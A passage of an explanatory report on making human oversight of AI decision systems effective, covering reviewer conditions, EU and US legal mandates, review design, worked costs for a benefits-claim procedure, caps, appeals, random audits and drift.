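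Even a threshold that nobody adjusts for convenience may be less reliable than it looks. In the hospital-records test, GLM-5.2 appeared to reach the 76 percent target with people reviewing only 10.9 percent of cases. Its estimated reliability was 76.2 percent, but the lower confidence limit was 72.5 percent, so it failed. Across all the targets the researchers tried, only 46 percent of thresholds chosen to meet the target exactly passed on new cases, compared with 95 percent of those chosen to exceed it by five percentage points. An organisation should choose its threshold on one set of cases, aiming above its target, and test it on another.

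Finally, a successful routing rule leaves reviewers with the hard cases. Suppose reviewers judge 95 percent of easy cases and 70 percent of hard ones correctly. If 80 percent of cases are easy, their overall accuracy is 90 percent. If the system takes over the easy cases, their accuracy falls to 70 percent, even though their skill hasn't changed. With reviewers at 70 percent, GPT-5.4 would have failed the hospital-records test, and Sonnet 5 would barely have passed. Hard cases also take longer, so a team that used to complete 500 reviews a day may complete only 250.

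Errors are more common among the cases that reach reviewers, which helps somewhat because people are better at finding things that aren't rare. But reviewers who never see an ordinary case may lose their sense of what one looks like, and new staff have no easy cases to learn on. An organisation should therefore measure the catch rate on the cases the rule selects, and base its staffing on how long those cases take to review.

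## Designing a review that can change the outcome

Even if a routing rule sends the right cases to a reviewer, the reviewer may be unable to do anything useful with them. An officer who sees only the earnings figure that triggered a flag can't tell whether the figure is wrong. Another officer may find the mistake but have no way to restart the payment.

### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what happens as a result. They also need epistemic access, meaning they know enough about the case to recognise a problem and choose a remedy. They need self-control, the ability to pay attention and carry out a decision. Finally, they need fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk.

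Sterz and colleagues drew these conditions partly from philosophical accounts of moral responsibility and treat each as a matter of degree. Assessors can use the list to decide what to examine, but not to predict what share of errors reviewers will catch.

| Condition | What an assessor can observe | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Power to alter the outcome | What happened after ten recent overrides, and how quickly | Payments stayed stopped after the reviewer released them |
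| Access to the facts | Whether an outside expert could reach the right answer from the records the reviewer can open | The file contains only the data the system used |
| Attention | Cases per hour, length of shifts, and catch rate at different times of day | The catch rate drops late in the shift |
| Motive | Targets, pay, paperwork, and what happens to people who override often | Accepting takes one click, but overriding requires a report |

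Some reviewers have what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a comment box that nobody reads. The simplest way to find these is to trace real overrides through to the final outcome. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. Reviewers whose decisions never have any effect may therefore stop trying to understand the cases, although the experiment measured perceptions rather than effort.

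Reviewers also need a motive to intervene, which is easy to overlook. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a medical commentary that lists knowledge, time, authority and the practical ability to intervene, but not motive. A reviewer can have all four and still approve everything because their manager counts only closed cases. Sterz and colleagues also describe role conflicts, such as when a hiring manager has to find the best candidates and check that the software treats candidates fairly. Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions can encourage care, but if only overrides need an explanation, some reviewers will avoid overriding.

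An assessor should also ask what the organisation expects the reviewer to achieve. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and producing better results than either the person or the system could alone. A clerk who can process claims by hand during a computer failure meets the first goal, but this doesn't show that the clerk can detect the system's errors while it is running.

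### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems, including many that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider (the company that supplies the system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system safely. According to *Beyond Automation*, Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

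Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. According to an explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the two people may include the system's operator.

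These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems in use before the relevant date generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities.

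Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors a reviewer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) expects that compliance tests could range from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but finding out whether reviewers press it when they should requires a test with known errors.

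Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it with safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

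The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation could add a person who approves everything. In response, European data protection regulators say in their guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, which argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so having a person at the end of the process doesn't necessarily take the earlier automated step outside Article 22.

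In the United States, the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) has applied to health insurers since the end of June 2026. Before an insurer denies a claim as not medically necessary, its medical director must individually review the denial. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The same rule covers direct denials of prior authorisation, the insurer's advance approval of care.

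According to the Arizona Legislature's records, the bill passed by the House would have banned using AI to deny such claims, but the final law doesn't mention AI. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) still describes the law, which the association proposed, as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker. The word "individually" seems to rule out signing denials in batches, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did. But the law sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't expressly require the director to open the patient's records. It also contains the word "solely", so a director who glances at the file before accepting the software's recommendation might comply.

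### How a mandate can legitimise a bad system

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, others require that people keep their discretion, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the last group defines "meaningful" precisely, but they generally expect reviewers to be able to override the system, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information without relying too much on the system.

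Green found little evidence that people can reliably review algorithms' recommendations. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges often overrode risk scores, but typically in harmful ways. They detained many defendants whom the tool had recommended for release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

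His second argument is that an ineffective check makes a poor system easier to adopt. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing defendants. This software predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court recognised that it could be wrong or biased but relied on the judges' discretion to deal with this. If judges can't reliably spot the software's errors, their discretion reassures the public without solving the problem. It also shifts the blame for errors from the officials who chose the system to the people who use it.

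Some guidance tries to prevent rubber-stamping by treating a decision as fully automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. Green objects that more overrides don't necessarily mean better decisions. A reviewer who needs to disagree with 5 percent of outputs can pick them at random, which satisfies the rule and makes an accurate system worse. He would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed review works. The agency would have to publish its justification for the public to examine and get approval from a democratic body before using the algorithm.

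Green's evidence ends in 2021, before current AI systems, but the newer experiments with doctors and radiologists also found that people often accept wrong advice. He acknowledges the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County as an exception. His article covers only people who review individual decisions, so it isn't an argument against audits or appeals.

### Responsibility without protection

Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint on behalf of reviewers in their BMJ article *Clinician in the loop*. They describe an endocrinologist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and considers it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary and potentially harmful procedure. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document their reasons and reassure the patient, and they may be liable for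 delaying cancer treatment if the tool is right.

The doctor in this example has the power to override the AI and probably enough medical knowledge to do so, but also has strong reasons not to. Doctors often have to make decisions that could turn out badly, and an AI warning may well deserve attention. But it is unfair that the doctor must answer for a tool that someone else designed and chose. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) notes that regulators and hospitals can do some of the governing of medical AI, but that a large part falls to the individual clinician.

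In a Lancet article summarised by Pakenham-Walsh (2026) in *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues call this kind of oversight more symbolic than substantive. They argue that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from properly questioning the AI, and that a single reviewer is poorly placed to detect harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. They say doctors in many poorer countries have so many patients that it is unrealistic to assume someone is always available to check. They propose treating AI as one voice in a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability to the organisations that design and deploy AI.

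The proposal on liability fits the four conditions well. Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A clinician who can't inspect the training data or detect a gradual decline in the system's accuracy shouldn't be responsible for either. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* would make developers responsible for documenting limitations and validating updates, and hospitals for local testing, training and monitoring. Clinicians would still be responsible for using their judgement to interpret the output for each patient, but not for every failure of the system.

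### The case for requiring review anyway

These critics show that a bad review can be worse than no review, but that doesn't mean the law should let organisations drop review whenever they like. Green himself rejects simply abandoning human oversight and leaving governments to depend on automated judgments.

An organisation that bears little of the loss from its errors, as HMRC did with Child Benefit, has little reason to pay for a good review. A legal duty makes the organisation pay for some protection before harm occurs. It can also help a reviewer who wants more time, because a manager who refuses then risks breaking the law.

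Even a poor review can prevent a lot of harm. Michigan's investigators made many mistakes, yet the state later reversed a much smaller share of their fraud findings than of those the computer made alone. Their mistakes didn't prove that the state would do better without them.

People may also have a claim to a hearing, whether or not it improves average accuracy. Someone accused of fraud may have an explanation that no database contains, and a person who can listen and act on it offers something that a more accurate score does not. In a survey cited by *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3 percent of patients thought it necessary for the doctor performing the endoscopy to provide oversight. These patients want oversight, though they may also assume that it works.

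The case for requiring human review is weaker where a person has nothing to add. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that on complex reasoning tasks, AI systems alone can outperform doctors who have access to the same systems. These tasks don't cover all of medical practice, but a law requiring a doctor to approve every answer could make some worse. The most defensible mandate would therefore cover decisions that take something important away from a person, require evidence that the review catches errors, and let an organisation remove the review if it can show that people are no worse off without it.

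### Judging before seeing the answer

A reviewer who sees the system's answer first tends to notice the evidence that supports it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score and then reads the defendant's file with that score in mind. One remedy is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the system's answer.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested how the timing of AI advice affected 19 veterinary radiologists looking for abnormalities in X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings immediately, while others had to give a provisional answer first. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer. Answering first didn't make the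 task take longer.

That finding about time may not carry over to other work. A radiologist has to look at the X-ray in any case, but a benefits officer who could check a suggested answer in five minutes might need 30 to reach one independently. Judging first also doesn't guarantee that people keep a correct answer. The physicians in the dermatology experiment had all answered alone first, and some still gave up correct answers after seeing a different answer from the AI.

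A less expensive approach is to keep reviewers from agreeing with the AI too quickly. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people. One design showed the AI's advice only on request, another asked people for an initial decision they could then revise, and the third made people wait for the advice. Together, these designs, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the advice with an explanation, but didn't eliminate it.

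Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy mental effort than to people who don't. An organisation that lets its staff choose the most pleasant interface may therefore choose the least effective one, and even a good design may not help the reviewers who need it most. A 30-second delay is minor on a single case, but over 10,000 cases it adds more than 83 hours of staff time.

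The trial in which physicians saw estimates of ChatGPT-5.1's accuracy suggests that prompts to reviewers can still help with newer systems, but it doesn't show how long the effect lasts. People get used to warnings that appear on every case, so an organisation should measure the share of errors that reviewers catch again after a few months.

Software can also offer the reviewer several possible answers. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts alone, and otherwise a person chooses. For certain tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from this set. But the right answer will sometimes be missing, and a reviewer who must choose from the set can't correct that error.

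### Explanations and outside evidence

In most of the experiments Green cites, explanations didn't help people make better use of predictions, although many policies assume that reviewers will catch more errors if the system explains its answers. Some explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. In one study, showing people how a model worked made them less able to detect its mistakes. A fluent explanation can make an answer seem well founded even if the reviewer has checked nothing.

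Explanations help in some conditions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. How much people relied on wrong advice depended on how hard the task was, how much effort the explanation took to check, and how much they could earn by being right. A path drawn through a maze is easy to check, and people have reason to use it if finding their own way would take much longer.

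A useful explanation points to something the reviewer can check. "This claim has a high-risk earnings pattern" gives a benefits officer nothing to check, whereas "the employer reported €1,950 for March, and the claimant declared €650" identifies two records to compare. Specific explanations may also save time.

If the employer's report is wrong, reading it again won't reveal the mistake. The reviewer needs evidence from another source, such as payslips, a phone call or a recent photograph. The child-welfare workers had such evidence, and Michigan's investigators could have asked employers for it. These cases can't show how many errors outside evidence would prevent in general, but reviewers can't find some errors without it.

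Outside evidence can also mislead, as it seems to have done when Recchia and colleagues let people research an AI's answers online. Someone who has already accepted an answer may look only for evidence that supports it. A reviewer should write down what evidence would show that the system is wrong, then look for it. Two databases don't count as separate sources if one copies its records from the other.

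The main drawback of obtaining evidence is the delay. An employer may take a week to reply, and a claimant may have no payslips. An agency that obtains evidence before stopping a payment may keep paying someone who isn't entitled. If it stops the payment first, the claimant goes without the money during the delay.

### A second reader

A second reviewer looking at the same screen as the first can add very little protection against errors. The AI Act relies on two reviewers being safer than one for biometric matches. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found in *Automation Bias and Errors* that two-person crews in a simulated flight task were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation didn't report and to follow its wrong instructions. The experiment is old and the crews worked together, so its results may not apply to two people who judge a case separately.

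A second reviewer is more useful if they don't know the first reviewer's answer. Even then, both may find the same cases difficult. In the earlier example of the weaker benefits system, first reviewers who catch 80 percent of wrong suspensions leave 1,980 of them among 9,000 justified ones. Second reviewers would have to examine all 10,980. If they also caught 80 percent of the remaining errors, 396 wrong suspensions would be left. If they caught only 30 percent, because the same records misled them too, 1,386 would be left.

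At €20 per case, the second reading would cost about €220,000. Even with the lower catch rate, it would prevent almost €1.2m in losses from wrong suspensions. But second reviewers can also release real frauds. If they did so in 10 percent of the justified cases, losing €4,000 each time, the agency would lose €3.6m, which is more than the second reading would save at either catch rate. When the two reviewers disagree, the agency should therefore have a third person look for further evidence rather than automatically accept the second answer.

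The MASAI trial of breast screening suggests that a second human reader isn't always the best use of staff. A second reader is probably most worthwhile for a small number of decisions with severe consequences, especially if that reader has different expertise or can obtain different evidence.

### Workload and interest in the work

Reviewers also need enough time to use the other safeguards. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues had five radiologists read CT scans at their normal speed and at twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed. The study was small and did not involve AI, but a hospital that expects AI to double its radiologists' output should test whether major misses increase.

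A limit on cases per day protects the quality of each review but can leave cases waiting. At double speed, the radiologists could have read 120 scans in the time they normally took for 60, with about 32 major misses. At normal speed, they would have had about 6 major misses and left 60 scans unread. If nobody ever read those 60, the faster pace might find more disease overall. A workload limit is therefore safe only if the organisation hires more people or can delay the remaining cases without much harm.

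The work also has to be interesting enough to hold someone's attention. Sterz and colleagues warn that people in badly designed jobs can override outputs just to feel needed. In the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants preferred to look for points the AI had awarded unjustly or to make sure that borderline students got a fair grade. They wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, meaningful work, and contact with other reviewers. The workshops recorded people's experiences and preferences, so they don't show that these changes would help reviewers catch more errors.

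An organisation can test small changes to its review process, such as giving reviewers an hour a week to discuss difficult cases or telling them what eventually happened in the cases they decided. Both take time away from reviewing, and discussion can spread a mistaken belief through a team, so the organisation should compare the share of errors reviewers catch before and after each change.

### Using AI to challenge a recommendation

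AI can also argue against a recommendation. Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave groups an AI recommendation and had a language model present objections. The results suggest that objections to the recommendation can help groups better judge when to rely on it, usually without making the task feel much more demanding.

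In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to a question about a story. The human judges hadn't read the story but could see quotations that software had confirmed were genuine. They chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who had no help. In this experiment, one of the two answers was always right, and the story contained the evidence. If a benefits file contains only a faulty earnings record, a debate between two models may not reveal what the person earned.

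A challenger can also lead a reviewer to abandon a correct decision, or raise so many weak objections that the reviewer stops reading them. If it uses the same underlying model as the system it challenges, it may miss the same errors. The tool is safer if it must link every objection to a document the reviewer can open. Any test should include correct recommendations, so that the organisation can measure how many of them reviewers overturn because of the objections.

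### Reviewing one suspended claim

Suppose Ana receives €900 a month in benefits. She declared wages of €650 for March, but her employer reported €1,950, so the system flags her claim for suspension. Her next payment is due in ten days. The following procedure, with estimated times, gives a reviewer the chance to correct a mistake before Ana loses any money.

1. The software marks the claim as suspended and immediately sends Ana a letter and a text message. These explain the mismatch, tell her what evidence would help, and give her a phone number. If nobody has made a decision by the payment date, the software pays her as usual. The agency doesn't treat a lack of reply as evidence of fraud.

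2. A reviewer opens Ana's declarations, payslips and earlier correspondence, but can't yet see the system's score or its reason for the flag. The reviewer records a provisional answer and notes what is missing. This takes 10 minutes. The reviewer may guess that the system flagged the claim, so the agency mixes in a few ordinary claims.

3. The software then shows the two wage figures and where each came from. The reviewer spends 5 minutes comparing them with the file and writes down what would prove the flag wrong, such as a payment that covered more than one month.

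4. The reviewer phones Ana and the employer's payroll office, which takes 15 minutes in all, spread over several days. The employer explains that a payroll fault delayed the wages for January and February, so it paid three months' wages together in March. It sends payslips showing €650 for each month. The agency's rules count wages in the month when a person earned them, so Ana's declaration was correct.

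5. An AI tool looks for reasons why releasing the payment might be a mistake. It asks whether Ana also declared her wages for January and February, and links to both declarations. The reviewer confirms in 5 minutes that she did.

6. The reviewer spends the last 5 minutes recording the decision and the evidence for it. The form is equally long for a release and a suspension. Releasing the claim takes effect immediately without a supervisor's approval, and the software confirms on the due date that the bank has received the payment.

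7. The reviewer reports the late wages as a possible cause of other wrong flags. A named manager has to respond within a day and can stop the system from suspending similar claims.

If the reviewer had decided to uphold the suspension, a second reviewer would have spent 20 minutes on the evidence without seeing the first decision or the system's score. A third person would have settled any disagreement. Ana would then have received written reasons and instructions for an appeal. If the employer hadn't replied by the payment date, the agency would have paid her and continued the inquiry, at the risk of having to recover €900 later.

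The first review takes 40 minutes. If an hour of staff time costs €60 including overheads, the first review costs €40 and a second costs €20. In the weaker benefits system, with a catch rate of 80 percent, about 58 percent of flagged claims would need a second review, so the average cost per flagged claim would be about €52. That is close to the €50 assumed in the earlier calculations. Reviewing all 18,900 flags this way would take about 16,000 hours, or the work of 11 people for a year.

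An assessor could check the procedure by looking at the logged times for 20 closed cases. The provisional answer should come before the reviewer sees the score, and the call to the employer should come before the decision. For every released claim, the bank record should show that the money arrived on time.

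## Containing and finding errors that no one reviewed

Reviewing every flagged claim as carefully as Ana's would take the agency about 16,000 hours and still leave the 981,100 unflagged claims unreviewed. Most organisations that use AI to sort cases will let some outputs take effect without a person examining them first. They can still limit the harm each mistake does, and they can check a sample of cases afterwards to estimate how many mistakes the system makes.

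### Milder and slower actions

An organisation can lower L, the loss per error, without changing the AI. The simplest way is to choose the mildest action that serves the purpose. A benefits agency with doubts about a claim could ask for documents, hold back one payment, suspend the claim, or end it and demand repayment. If the purpose is to stop paying people who have moved abroad, sending a letter before suspending the claim works almost as well as suspending it immediately, and costs only an extra payment or two.

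When HMRC used travel data to check Child Benefit claims in 2025, it stopped payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, although it knew that the data recorded people's intention to travel and not whether they had left. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family who never boarded their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Since HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it has given claimants a month to prove that they are eligible before it suspends anything, according to the National Audit Office. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reports that claimants then get another month before HMRC considers ending the claim.

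A month's notice costs money because people who aren't entitled get one more payment. In the earlier example of the weaker benefits system, 9,000 flags are right and 9,900 are wrong. If each claimant receives €900 a month and the agency never recovers the extra payments, notice costs €8.1m. If 70 percent of the wrongly flagged people show within the month that they are entitled, notice prevents about €13.9m in losses. Notice pays for itself if at least 41 percent of them do so, before counting the staff time to read the replies.

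A suspension can also expire automatically. Ghanem recommends this for software that defends computer networks, which could block a suspicious source without human approval, provided the block lifts after a set time. A benefits agency could restore a suspended payment after 14 days unless an official has confirmed the suspension. If officials were too busy to review suspensions in time, the agency would pay some people who aren't entitled, instead of leaving genuine claimants without money.

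In Ghanem's untested proposal, an accountable person decides in advance which actions the system may take alone. These must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Any other action requires approval, and the system may not take it if there isn't time to wait for that approval.

Reversing a decision doesn't always undo the harm it caused. An agency can restore a payment after three months, but this doesn't undo an eviction that happened while the payment was stopped. The agency should therefore put a delay before the step that does lasting harm, such as ending a claim or passing a debt to a collection agency. The delay slows every case, including those the system got right. This is usually tolerable when collecting a debt, but not when responding to a network attack in progress.

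### Caps and automatic halts

A cap on the number of actions per hour or per day limits how many errors a fault can cause before somebody notices it. If the million benefit claims arrive evenly over 250 working days, the weaker system normally flags about 76 a day. A fault that makes it flag 10 percent of genuine claims instead of 1 percent would raise that to about 432 a day, 396 of them wrongly flagged. If the agency takes ten working days to notice, nearly 4,000 people would lose their payments by mistake. A cap of 100 suspensions a day would reduce that to about 920. On normal days the cap would delay very few suspensions, because the number of flags would rarely reach 100 by chance.

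Caps slow work down far more when there are many cases. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October 2025. When it restarted, it capped new cases at 50 a week, then 100 from the second half of April. At 50 a week, the first batch alone would have taken about nine years. Such a low cap makes sense only while an organisation is finding out whether its process works, and HMRC plans to raise the cap as monitoring results come in.

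An automatic halt stops the system when something looks unusual. In the example above, a rule that halts suspensions when daily flags reach twice their normal level would stop the faulty system on the first day. An agency could also halt the system if flags from one region suddenly increase, or if more people than usual prove a flag wrong. Each false alarm delays valid actions until someone investigates, so a very sensitive rule can waste a lot of time. An automatic halt also can't detect a fault that was there from the start, because the "normal" level already includes it.

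The organisation also has to decide what happens while the system is stopped. A benefits system should keep paying people, and a hospital whose ranking tool has stopped needs another way to prioritise its scans. Ghanem recommends regular drills that record how long it takes to stop the system.

These measures mainly limit the harm from wrong flags. To limit the harm from missed cases, an organisation can keep low ranks from being permanent, for example by moving cases up the queue the longer they wait. Some newer and more urgent cases will then wait longer. Meta's rule of closing unreviewed reports after 48 hours instead makes a low rank permanent for any report not reached in that time.

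### Notice and a fast appeal

The person affected can sometimes correct a mistake faster than any reviewer could find it, because they know where they live and what they earned. They need a notice that explains what the system found, what will happen and when, and how to object. The appeal should go to someone who can reverse the action the same day without another department's approval. Appeals take staff time, but they delay the original action only if the organisation waits to act until it has decided the appeal.

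HMRC's first notices made objecting difficult. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with over 70 standard questions, while the letter for other destinations was six pages long. HMRC had handled more than 22,500 calls about the checks by February 2026. During October and November 2025, it began letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without further documents and restored some payments automatically.

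HMRC had completed about 76 percent of its enquiries into claims that proved eligible by mid-November, and 93 percent by the end of December. But it couldn't tell the National Audit Office how long, on average, families had waited for their payments to resume. Without that figure, an agency can't estimate the loss per error or judge whether its appeals are fast enough.

### Why appeals undercount errors

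As with YouTube's removals, appeals usually reveal only a small part of a system's errors, and the number of remaining errors can be very uncertain. For example, only 11.5 percent of denials by Medicare Advantage insurers, the private insurers in the US public programme for older people, led to an appeal, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. The insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7 percent of the appealed denials. These figures cover all denials, whether or not an insurer used AI.

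Multiplying the two percentages shows that about 9 percent of all denials were reversed. Nobody tested the 88.5 percent that were not appealed. If the appealed denials were typical, about four in five of all denials should have been reversed. If people appealed only when they had a very strong case, the true share could be only slightly above 9 percent.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that the original request may have lacked documents. In the 2025 figures, 67 percent of appeals succeeded in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47 percent in private plans under Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. Insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they receive, so one that reports a success rate of zero may have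 rejected every appeal or had none.

When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. A US government inspector has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to look closely at the first appeal, which may help explain the higher success rate. The automatic referral also gives a second opinion to patients who are too ill or tired to continue.

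Many people never make a first appeal. Some don't know about the decision, like the claimants in Michigan whose questionnaires went to an online mailbox they had no reason to check. Others lack the time, documents or money to dispute it. Nobody can appeal against a low rank they never see. A patient whose scan is at the bottom of the queue may notice only that the result is taking a long time.

Unfinished cases can also hide errors. By the end of October 2025, HMRC had confirmed that about 15 percent of the claimants it had flagged were eligible, according to BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*, but well over half eventually proved eligible. Anyone who publishes such a count should also give the number of open cases.

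A sudden rise in successful appeals is still a good reason to halt the system and investigate. A fall is harder to interpret, because the system may have improved or a longer appeal form may have discouraged people from appealing.

### Auditing the unreviewed stream

To estimate how many errors nobody has reported, an organisation needs to examine cases that it selects at random.

1. List every case that took effect without review, including those the system passed over, ranked low or closed. For a benefits agency, this means unflagged claims as well as automatic suspensions.

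2. Have software draw the sample, so that nobody can leave out awkward cases.

3. Give the cases to auditors who can't see the system's score or the action that followed. If the file doesn't contain enough evidence to decide a case, they should obtain more.

4. Take extra cases from groups in which a mistake would do grave harm or in which the data is known to be poor.

5. Compare the auditors' answers with the system's, and put right any mistakes for the people affected.

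The fourth step matters because an average can hide a group that fares much worse. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that insurers deny requests for care after a hospital stay at much higher rates than requests for care in general. Those denials may be justified, but a random sample of a few hundred requests might include too few of them for an auditor to tell.

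### What 3,000 cases without an error show

Suppose that the auditors examine 3,000 random cases and find no errors. If e is the share of all cases that are wrong, the chance that n random cases contain no errors is

(1 − e)ⁿ

The highest plausible error rate, at 95 percent confidence, is the rate at which the chance of finding no errors in n cases is 5 percent. For large samples, it is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With n at 3,000, the limit is 0.1 percent. The earlier figure of 2,995 error-free cases comes from the exact formula.

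In a stream of 1,000,000 cases, the audit therefore can't rule out about 1,000 errors. The weaker benefits system misses 1,000 frauds among the 981,100 claims it doesn't flag. A random sample of 3,000 of those claims would contain three frauds on average, but about one sample in 21 would contain none, which might lead the agency to conclude that the system misses nothing.

The limit rises quickly once auditors find errors.

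| Errors found in 3,000 cases | Best estimate per million | Upper limit per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 333 | about 1,580 |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 2,580 |
| 10 | 3,333 | about 5,650 |

These limits assume that auditors notice every error in the sample. If they notice only 80 percent of errors, the limit after an audit that finds none is about 1,250 per million. The organisation can measure the percentage they notice by planting known errors in the sample.

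If an audit takes as long as the first review of Ana's claim, auditing 3,000 cases takes 2,000 hours and costs €120,000. Lowering the limit to 100 errors per million would mean auditing 30,000 cases, at a cost of €1.2m. That would be far too much to spend on finding misdirected letters that cost €2 each to fix. But if each error costs €50,000, then 1,000 undetected errors cost €50m, and the larger audit could easily be worthwhile.

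Enlarging the sample for a high-consequence group usually takes fewer audits than enlarging the whole sample. If 10,000 of the million cases are decisions to end a benefit, a simple random sample of 3,000 would include only about 30 of them. Finding no errors in those 30 leaves an upper limit of 9.5 percent on the error rate, or 950 people who may have lost their benefits by mistake. If the agency instead audits 1,000 of these decisions and 2,000 other cases, and again finds no errors, the limit for benefit endings falls to 0.3 percent, or 30 people, but the limit for the other cases rises from about 0.1 to 0.15 percent.

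When the agency calculates an overall error rate, it has to weight each group by its share of all cases. Suppose auditors find 20 errors among the 1,000 benefit endings they check and 2 among the 2,000 other cases. Dividing 22 by 3,000 gives an error rate of 0.7 percent, which is much too high because benefit endings are a third of the sample but only 1 percent of all cases. Applying each group's error rate to all the cases in that group gives an estimate of 200 wrong endings and 990 other errors, or about 0.12 percent of all cases.

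### Drift

An audit describes only the period it covers. Accuracy can later change, or drift, because different people apply, the conditions reflected in the data change, or someone alters the system or the process around it. A reviewer who sees one case at a time may not notice a gradual change, so monitoring for drift is part of what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight.

In HMRC's 2024 pilot, 54 percent of the matches it investigated turned out to be ineligible claimants, compared with 38 percent in the wider rollout in 2025. By the rollout, HMRC had stopped checking at the outset whether payroll tax records showed that the person still worked in the UK. The Home Office, which supplied the travel data, had begun to look for absences over five years instead of one.

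Dropping the payroll check led to needless suspensions, but it doesn't obviously explain the lower percentage, because both figures count people whom a payroll check cleared as eligible. HMRC attributes the difference to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. If that is right, some ineligible people may have kept their benefit in the rollout, or some eligible people may have lost theirs in the pilot because they couldn't produce the documents. Either way, the pilot did not reliably predict the results of the rollout.

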